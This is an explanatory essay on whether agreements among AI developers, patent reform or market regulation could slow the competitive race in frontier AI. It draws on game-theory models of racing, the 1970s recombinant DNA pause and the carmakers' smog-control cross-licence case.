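# Can agreements among AI developers, patent reform or market regulation slow the AI race?

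## Why AI developers race, and what could slow them

Rival AI companies say they want to slow down, but each says it cannot do so alone because the others would press ahead.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

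In a racing dynamic, each developer moves faster or takes less care than it would choose to without competition. This can happen even if no developer is foolish or greedy. A company may believe that another year of testing would be good for everyone, itself included, and still skip it. If the company waits and its competitors don't, the world gets an untested product anyway and the company loses its customers.

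Agreements among developers, patent reform and market regulation have all been tried in other industries. With an agreement, a company that trusts its rivals to hold back has less to fear from holding back itself. Patent reform changes the reward for coming first, because patents and licences determine how much of a market an inventor keeps and who else may use the invention. Market regulation can make a rushed product costly or impossible to sell. Which of these might work depends on what drives the AI race, and there is a fair amount of theory about that.

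### A race with one winner

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is set by luck, with any value between zero and a ceiling µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

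A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has one chance in *n* of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

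When µ and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams produce one 80 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60 per cent. More competitors increase the risk because the gain from cutting a corner stays the same as the field grows, but each team has less to lose by it, since it probably wasn't going to win.

Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Take two teams with full enmity and µ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, the formulas give zero risk. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. If everyone knows everything, the risk is five in twelve, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worth taking even greater risks to win.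 But full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. Adding competitors can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

All of this rests on the strong assumptions that there is one finish line and one winner, that the smallest lead decides the race, and that teams choose their safety level once, cannot wait and learn, and cannot make agreements. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, pointed out that AI may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies struggle to stay ahead and nobody ever crosses a finish line. The years since look more like that, with each new model holding the lead for a few months. But a perpetual race can still end with one winner if some advance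 is large enough.

### Time, laggards and secrets

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) accounts for time by splitting the race into rounds. A careful developer pays a small cost each round. A careless one avoids the cost and moves faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers in a simulated population then copy whichever strategy seems to earn more.

When the final prize is close and dwarfs what developers earn along the way, the outcome depends on how risky carelessness is. If carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, caution prevails without outside help when the risk of a setback is above 0.78. Below 0.33, carelessness prevails and developers as a group are better off for it. Between those values, all would do better if all were careful, but copying drives them to carelessness. Regulation improves matters only in this range.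 When the prize is far off, careful developers do much better, and so do those who start carefully and then copy their rival's last move.

The advice not to intervene against haste when risk is low calls for considerable caution, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race. They find the same pattern when a setback also hits the other developers, but the average still excludes anyone outside the race.

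*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition between states rather than firms. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and keep learning. In this model, the danger is often greatest when rivals are evenly matched, but not when enmity is high and the state that is behind still has a chance. That state has a strong incentive to gamble on something it barely understands, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A state with no hope of winning gives up. Safety research that makes the riskiest version somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because rivals who had been holding back now deploy it. Lowering enmity never increases the risk, which agrees with the 2013 model.

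*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) partly reverses the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about knowing a rival's capability. It found that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but abandon safety when they discover they are level. On balance, races are less dangerous when capabilities are known than when they are private, except in very decisive races, where a small lead brings a large advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the extreme case of a decisive race, so its warning probably applies more to the final stage of AI development than to ordinary model releases.

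### Why a promise might hold

Nobody in these models makes a promise, and the companies are proposing to make one. The textbook way to study that is a repeated game. Two companies choose in each period whether to go slow or fast, and they earn as follows (the row company's payoff comes first):

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company goes fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

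If the two companies play this prisoner's dilemma once, both go fast. Going fast earns a company 5 instead of 3 if its rival goes slow, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival goes fast. Each company therefore ends up with 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had gone slow.

Suppose the companies play this game indefinitely, and let δ be the weight that each puts on the next period relative to the present one. Both promise to go slow, and each will respond to a defection (breaking the agreement to gain an advantage over those who keep it) by going fast for ever. A company that keeps the promise gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). A company that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The promise is worth keeping when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when δ is at least 0.5.

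Suppose instead that a defection stays hidden for two periods. The defector collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, so the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², and δ must be at least 0.71. With four hidden periods, it must be at least 0.84. For a company with a δ of 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5. Defecting is worth 6.5 if the rival notices at once and 8.9 if the rival takes two periods to notice, so the delay alone is enough to make the company defect.

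The case for verification, meaning ways for others to check that a party is keeping its commitment, is that it shortens the time during which a party can benefit from cheating, even if no one becomes more honest. It provides different information from the kind that did harm in the 2013 model, where the teams had no agreement to check and learned only how small their leads were.

If someone may soon win the race outright, the agreement is weaker in two ways. First, the weight δ includes the chance that there will be a next period. A patient company that would otherwise have a weight of 0.9, but sees a 45 per cent chance in each period that the race will end, has an effective weight of just under 0.5, so the promise fails even if defection is visible at once. Second, defecting may win the race. At a weight of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 and defecting 9. But if one period of running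 ahead also brings a one in six chance of a final victory worth 50, that is enough to make defecting worth more. Askell and colleagues also argue that very rapid progress turns a repeated game into something close to a single round. The obvious way for progress to become that rapid is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei writes that this has begun across the industry.

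The same reasoning applies to states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of a working agreement at 1 and compares it with the value of defecting, which depends on how likely the first defector is to win the race that follows. That chance may be close to 50 per cent if the defection is detected quickly, but far higher if the defector gets a long head start. If victory is worth 2, defeat is worth 0, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, then defecting is worth 0.9 under quick detection, slightly less than the agreement. It is worth 1.62 if secrecy raises the defector's chance of winning to 90 per cent.

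Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether two profit-seeking firms would ever pace themselves without a government. (Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI abilities advance, without stopping development.) In their model safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, and each firm picks its own speed between zero and one. Once the leader is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race:

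- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing cannot last. Inspectors would not help, because both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing breaks down. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will.
- Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects of the other.

In one example, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the middle band runs from 0.5 to 1. The hazard is 0.9, which falls within it. Both firms would prefer to pace, but the leader races because slowing down while its rival keeps racing would earn it about 1.5 per cent less than racing from the start.

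In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also hide their progress for a while, as AI companies do when they use an AI system internally before releasing it. If the danger never rises above the upper value, firms can sustain pacing in the middle band only when this lag is short enough. Pacing is easier to sustain when firms are more patient or safety research is faster. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier than the model implies.

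The arithmetic leaves out outsiders, the firms or countries that can do the restricted work but are not party to the agreement. Threatening to go fast does not deter an outsider that is already going fast. The members either accept earning 0 against it or find some other leverage over it.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and they fit the table of payoffs closely:

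- High trust: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth a lot (the 3).
- Low exposure: a company that holds back alone does not lose much (the 0).
- Low advantage: a company that exploits another's restraint does not gain much (the 5).
- Shared downside: a race is bad for everyone in it (the 1).

In a single round with these payoffs, trust does not lead to cooperation, though it gets most of the attention in public discussion. A company that is certain its rival will cooperate still earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so the payoffs have to change. One way to change them is to compensate whoever is behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard stays out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

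Law is the more familiar way to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 on going fast reduces the 5 to 2 and the 1 to −2, so going slow is the better choice whatever the rival does, even in a single round. Askell and colleagues argue that drug makers, who also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and wary customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They also compare two American schemes of self-regulation. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, probably in part because the nuclear scheme is backed by a federal regulator that can impose penalties. A private agreement combined with the threat of a public penalty may well do better than either alone.

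### Is it an arms race at all?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the race itself in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay for people who feared AI but had dismissed slowing it as hopeless.

Her argument starts from a plain arms race. Weapons cost one unit, and whoever has more of them takes ten units from the other side, so building is always the better choice. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both sides lose ten. If destruction is certain, building is pointless whatever the other side does, and a rival is no reason to hurry. If the chance is 50 per cent, the best move is to build if the other side builds and pass if it passes. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she objected to the arms-race comparison more simply, arguing that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner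 of this one may be the AI.

Grace's payoffs imply exact cut-offs, and they have the same shape as Fudenberg and Koh's. So does the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title matches the worry about capable laggards. As *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules, for a rerun with language models as players, cutting corners pays better in every single round, and its cost arrives only at the end, as a chance of losing everything. For companies that are either always careful or always careless:

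| | Racing only | Racing or restraint | Restraint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace: chance that building destroys everything | below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| *Falling Behind*: chance that constant corner-cutting loses everything | below 0.515 | 0.515 to 0.921 | above 0.921 |
| Fudenberg and Koh's example: hazard rate of disaster | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |

The particular numbers mean little, since the payoffs are invented. Grace mentions that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, which in her game would be an ordinary arms race. But in her game, extinction is no worse than losing the contest. If it were ten times worse, the lower cut-off would fall from 45 per cent to about 8, while the upper one would stay at 90. Anyone whose estimate falls between the two cut-offs should want everybody to stop, but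 should keep going for as long as the others do. The companies describe their own position in roughly this way, and they need not be hypocritical in doing so.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also formalizes the opposing view. It models the contest between powers as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Whoever pauses alone falls behind, so everyone cuts safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows only because the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both sides. The justification for leaving this out is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and a misbehaving AI a later one. That may be how governments think, but it doesn't show that they would be right.

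Grace also argues from history that valuable technologies do not always arrive on schedule, though people often assume they will. Her examples are nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, and human cloning and genetic modification. Countries with quite different politics have avoided cloning and genetically modifying humans without a treaty, and a scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of babies. She thinks such restraint can happen without a world government if enough people in enough places conclude that a technology should be avoided, or fear the disapproval of those who do.

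She was answering several objections, three of them from the writer Scott Alexander. The objections were that slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and the careful companies, leaving AI development to reckless ones, that coordinating the whole world looks close to impossible, and that a campaign against AI progress would make enemies of AI researchers, whose goodwill matters for safety. She replied to the last objection that most researchers do not want to destroy the world either, so asking them for caution is hardly a betrayal. She also noted that if China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

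Grace's reply about the reckless rival is her most interesting and least secure. In one version of her model, unsafe AI carries a 7 per cent chance of doom, and the opponent has worse judgement and spends nothing on safety. The best policy is still to put everything into safety and let the opponent win, because Grace assumes that half of the safety work transfers to the opponent. If the opponent ignores the work, or the work doesn't fit its systems, the case for letting the opponent win is much weaker. Grace claims only that the right speed is far from obvious.

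The historical list is also an imperfect guide to AI, because few of the technologies on it promised a lasting advantage to whoever moved first, and several were slowed largely because the public disliked them. Frontier AI has more than a billion users and very large sums invested in it. The list shows that profitable technologies have sometimes been slowed, but not how to slow one that its developers are rushing to build.

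### What to ask of a slowdown

Four questions apply to any attempt to hold back a technology, whether it is a battleship, a drug or a language model.

An agreement or law has slowed AI development if work happened later than it would have otherwise. Such delays are harder to count than signatures and statutes. Developers can also continue the same work under another name or move to work the rule doesn't cover.

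An agreement among three companies may only hand the lead to a fourth that stayed outside. Judging by the models, an outsider is especially worrying when it is just far enough behind to gamble.

Whether an agreement holds depends partly on whether others can detect a defection, and how soon. In the repeated game, hiding a defection for two periods instead of one was enough to break a promise, and real inspectors may need much longer than that to detect one.

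A slowdown may not make anyone safer if nobody uses the extra time. Grace's own list includes the American drug regulator's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year, and it is hard to see how the ban made anyone safer. Similarly, Amodei says he thought little of the 2023 proposals to pause AI because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He thinks today's models are good enough to study, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

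## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1976

In 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments in the new field of recombinant DNA. The scientists seem to have done so, although no treaty or statute required it. People who hope that AI developers might agree to hold back often cite this case.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made of pieces from different organisms. Biologists cut the pieces with an enzyme that leaves matching "sticky" ends, so frog DNA, for example, will join with bacterial DNA. They often attach the foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can carry and copy. A bacterium with the new plasmid passes on the foreign DNA when it divides.

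The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The biologists feared that a microbe carrying a toxin gene, a gene for antibiotic resistance or part of a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread, though nobody knew how likely this was.

### One laboratory stops first

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, halted a line of work in his own lab before he asked other scientists to stop. In 1971, his student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, describe how Pollack heard about the plan while teaching a summer course and feared that the experiment might give people cancer. Mertz dropped the experiment, and that winter Berg suspended the whole line of work.

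*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Berg's group then lost its claim to be first, which upset Berg. In 1972, Mertz and a colleague discovered how easily one enzyme could join DNA from any two sources, but she sterilised the hybrid molecules she made instead of putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who worked with plasmids and had no tumour viruses to worry about, went ahead. By October 1973 they had copied frog genes in bacteria with the help of John Morrow, another of Berg's students.

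Berg's restraint didn't prevent the experiment he was worried about. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists requesting plasmids wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus work he had given up two years earlier. He was in the position of the company that slows down while its rival keeps moving fast.

### What the scientists agreed

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published their request on 26 July 1974. They asked everyone to defer two kinds of experiment:

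- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or new combinations of resistance genes;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also advised caution in joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask anyone to stop doing it. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. Meanwhile, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would set up an advisory committee, and scientists would hold an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

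The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, almost a third of them from outside the United States, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, with some loud dissent, that most of the work should resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

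| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals, in bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps microbes in |
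| High | Some experiments with disease-causing organisms | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste |

A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, working with toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The most useful idea at Asilomar was probably to weaken the bacteria used in the experiments. A strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory is much less of a worry if someone spills it, and the participants thought such strains could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They agreed to share the strains freely, and researchers impatient to resume their work now had a practical step they could take towards doing so.

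The NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in July 1976. Each experiment received two ratings, P1 to P4 for the laboratory and EK1 to EK3 for the bacteria, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH began relaxing the rules for DNA from higher organisms in late 1978. By 1995, most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught some of them (Berg and Singer, *The recombinant DNA controversy*, 1995).

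### How well it held, and what it delayed

Berg and Singer write that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase. This is not independent evidence, because Berg and Singer helped organise Asilomar and the letter had provided for no inspections. But Yi, who is much less admiring, describes a breach of the later guidelines and no breach of the pause itself.

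"Universally" can only refer to open science. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, among other things to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first kind of experiment in the letter. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its institute directors defected in 1989. The pause had no way to detect or restrain outsiders like this.

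Most of the deferred work was delayed seven months, from the letter to the end of the conference. The NIH guidelines came out nearly two years after the letter, and laboratories that wanted to do the riskiest experiments waited longer or had to find another way.

Copying the natural human gene for insulin required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer, who co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, had chemists build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines mainly targeted unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, which an artificial gene did not contain. Genentech's bacteria were making insulin by September 1978, about four years after the letter. Berg and Singer say that products took longer than the optimists of 1975 had expected, but they blame the difficulty of the science. The pause probably delayed new medicines by months rather than years.

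### Why scientists kept to it

Researchers in the field depended on each other for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the cutting enzyme and Cohen had the plasmid that worked, so a request for supplies could reveal what someone was planning. Such requests had alarmed Berg in the first place.

A biologist also gained little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the violation to colleagues and journal editors throughout the field. Unlike the hidden defections in the repeated game, a violation would have been detected almost as soon as the biologist benefited from it.

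The NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. This became a formal sanction only once the guidelines existed, but researchers in 1974 already knew who funded their laboratories. They also faced the threat of legislation. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that the participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want to leave the rules to others. Federal, state and local politicians proposed controls in the following years, though the National Library of Medicine says none became law.

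The request's limited scope also helped. Scientists could continue most of their work, they knew when the meeting would take place, and the people asking had stopped the same experiments themselves. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes this as taking responsibility publicly.

Some Europeans saw it differently. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, remembered someone telling him that the Americans were running a "closed shop". They had obtained the first results, this person said, and would probably carry on while discouraging everyone else. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, found that Berg worked to bring Europeans into the planning, partly because the conference would have had no international weight without them. A British government committee was already studying the same risks, and in its January 1975 report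 it was fairly optimistic about controlling them. Europe's main association of molecular biologists then pressed for similar rules on both sides of the Atlantic, so that neither side would lose ground.

The restrictions were weakest where money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. By 1977, several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the problem on 4 February, but the work continued until early March, and the laboratory destroyed the clones only later. The incident became known through rumours. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists there "it seemed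 almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Private companies without NIH funding, however, have followed the guidelines voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that regulation made a commercial industry possible in the Boston area, where local governments wrote their own rules. A company that expects to operate for years may well prefer clear rules to a dispute with its neighbours. The trouble in San Francisco, by contrast, arose in a race to be first.

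### Was it the right pause?

Many biologists came to think that their worries had been largely unfounded. Berg and Singer agree that the people who saw no danger turned out to be right, since scientists had by then done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Europe's new molecular biology laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that the relaxed rules soon made obsolete.

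Their defence is that nobody had the evidence in 1974, and that the guidelines were easy to loosen once it arrived. This is a good defence of the decision, but the pause is poor evidence that slowing a technology saves lives, because the danger it guarded against mostly did not exist. The main benefits were better laboratory practice and, according to Berg, public trust.

Waiting also does harm, and some scientists said so at the time. At a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, Francis Black of Yale argued that the lives cancer research would save might justify the work even if five or ten people died. The argument is uncomfortable, but anyone proposing a pause has to answer it. That was fairly easy in this case because the pause was short.

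A second complaint was about who made the decisions. David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss both eugenics and who should control the research, but did not invite him. Fifty years later, Roy Curtiss, who attended, told Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work".

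Berg and Singer reply that they limited the agenda on purpose because they had little time and the applications were speculative. Berg adds that more than a tenth of the participants came from the news media and were free to report the quarrels. Their reasons for limiting the agenda seem sound for human genetic engineering, since nobody could do it in 1975. They are much weaker for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was already developing. The narrower agenda that the critics object to probably helped the scientists agree within four days.

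Several writers marking the anniversary think the harm came later. An essay on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, argues that scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually create distrust. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of the wider world.

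### Two later attempts

Biologists and governments have since tried similar pauses on gain-of-function research, with less success. This research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, and the controversial experiments make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work for a year from January 2012. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government halted new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The NIH exempted some affected projects. The halt ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

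So a funder can stop work it pays for, even for three years, without everyone's consent. But the halt did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories, and scientists were still arguing about the research long after the halt ended. Scientists also lacked the safeguard that weakened bacteria had provided in 1975, because an experiment meant to show what makes a virus more dangerous may not work with a harmless version.

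The other case is heritable human gene editing, which means changing embryos in ways their descendants will inherit. *Trust in Science* notes that its early history closely followed that of recombinant DNA in the 1970s, with informal discussions, then published calls for a ban on certain uses, then a large conference. The calls came in March 2015. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that making edited babies would be irresponsible until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society.

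In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Researchers around the world condemned him, but the girls had already been born. KQED's *Science summit denounces gene edited babies claim but rejects moratorium* reported that a second summit, in Hong Kong, still refused to endorse a blanket moratorium because the technique might one day prevent serious genetic diseases. David Baltimore chaired the summit. Four months later Berg, who had signed the 1974 letter with Baltimore, took the opposite side and joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a moratorium.

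A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. No binding worldwide moratorium followed, and NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) reported that bioethicists were alarmed by renewed interest in editing embryos. Most scientists had kept to the norm, but He broke it in secret and published nothing until it was too late to stop him.

### How AI differs

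According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people now ask whether each powerful new technology is "another Asilomar moment". AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up principles. AI does resemble recombinant DNA in some ways. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) sees in both cases the problem that nobody wants to slow down alone. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites an earlier study by Grace that found other similarities, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. AI also has only a few frontier developers, and some of the loudest warnings come from people who build the technology. Berg thought the public believed the biologists because they were warning about their own work.

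But the biologists of 1974 had much less money at stake. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work again where there was strong economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement. He was writing about stem cells and modified crops, but his point about economic self-interest applies very well to AI. Amodei also says that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom. In their commercial incentives, AI companies are more like the insulin laboratories of 1977, which sometimes broke their rules, than like the laboratories that kept to the pause.

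AI companies also have no common funder that could cut all of them off. They can benefit from new models without publishing anything, by using them internally, whereas a biologist who hid a forbidden experiment would usually have given up the rewards of publishing it.

Finally, it is much harder to specify what AI companies should stop doing. The 1974 letter named two kinds of experiment and a date for a meeting. The pacing that Amodei proposes covers capabilities in general, so other companies have less to check and no obvious point at which to resume. AI researchers also don't yet have an equivalent of the weakened bacterium that would let them continue nearly all of their work at much lower risk. And when a company near the front calls for a slowdown, its rivals have the same reason for suspicion as the Europeans who complained of a closed shop.

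## The American carmakers' agreement on smog controls, 1953 to 1969

In 1953, American carmakers began to cooperate on technology to reduce smog from their cars. The US government later accused them of using that cooperation to delay the technology, whereas the biologists of 1974 held back experiments that they thought might be dangerous. The case bears on AI because the carmakers shared their inventions, which is one way to make a race less intense.

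### Smog and the joint programme

Los Angeles officials first tried to reduce visible pollution, such as smoke from oil and rubbish fires, but that pollution did not explain the stinging eyes and damaged crops. Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the main cause in the early 1950s. Petrol vapour seems harmless by itself, but in sunlight it reacts with ozone and other substances to form irritants and haze. By 1959, the city's pollution officials blamed car exhaust for 60 to 66 per cent of the smog. The carmakers reprinted these and other California records for the Supreme Court in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971).

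The companies set up a joint research programme in 1953 through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It cost about $1 million a year, which would have been about 12 cents a car at the 1966 level of American production, 8.6 million cars. On 1 July 1955 the companies added a cross-licence, which let each of them use the others' existing and future patents on pollution controls without paying royalties.

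The research was difficult. Engineers first worked on cutting off the fuel when a car slowed down, because they thought deceleration caused more than half of a car's smog. Better instruments showed that it caused less than a quarter. The engineers then turned to the exhaust pipe, where they could burn off unburned fuel with a chemical catalyst or in a small furnace called an afterburner. Los Angeles officials unanimously praised the industry's research team in 1959, although no device was yet ready for cars already on the road.

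### How sharing removes the prize

Drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since nearly all the benefit went to other people. California legislators expected buyers to resist a device that would cost at least $125 to $200. An inventor's best hope of profit was probably for the state to require such devices, so that rivals had to pay for the design.

The royalty-free cross-licence took away the carmakers' hope of profiting from a patent by inventing a device first. Suppose that any of four carmakers can finish a device a year sooner by spending an extra $30 million. If it owns the patent alone and charges each of its three rivals $15 million for a licence, it makes a profit of $15 million. Under the cross-licence it collects nothing and loses the $30 million. The companies also no longer need to fear coming second, because a slower company doesn't owe the inventor $15 million.

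Free sharing lowers what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity, because it makes a rival's success worth almost as much to a company as its own. If AI companies shared their inventions this way, each would have less reason to cut safety to win. But the carmakers were sharing inventions that reduced harm, so weakening the race to develop them could leave the public worse off.

The effect of a licence depends heavily on whether it covers future inventions. If companies share only what they already have, the laggards catch up with the leader, and whoever makes the next invention still profits from it. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the states that abandon safety are those that discover they are level, so this kind of sharing could make an AI race worse. Sharing future inventions as well removes the advantage of being first to the next one.

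Even then, a company that is first can gain customers and a good reputation while its rivals catch up. To remove those rewards, companies would also have to agree on when to use an invention and what to tell the public about it. The US government accused the carmakers of agreeing on both.

### What the government alleged

The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association on 10 January 1969. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the suit also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators and traced the alleged delay back to 1953. Fifteen states took up the accusation the next year. According to the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), the companies had agreed to:

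- develop and install pollution controls without competing with each other;
- install new equipment only on a date they had all accepted;
- limit publicity about their research;
- appraise outsiders' patents jointly, and insist that if one company obtained a licence, the others could have equally good terms.

The last of these would have discouraged inventors outside the industry. An inventor normally gets a good price by offering a device to one carmaker before the others. If the carmakers all appraise it together and none can gain an advantage over the rest, none has a reason to bid up the price.

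The states described in detail two delays to positive crankcase ventilation, which stops petrol vapour from escaping after it leaks past an engine's pistons. The companies put crankcase controls on their 1961 models in California. The states alleged that the companies could have done the same across the country for 1962, and that some were willing to, but all agreed to wait until 1963. The states also alleged that in late 1962 and 1963 the companies agreed to delay an improved version that California was planning to require.

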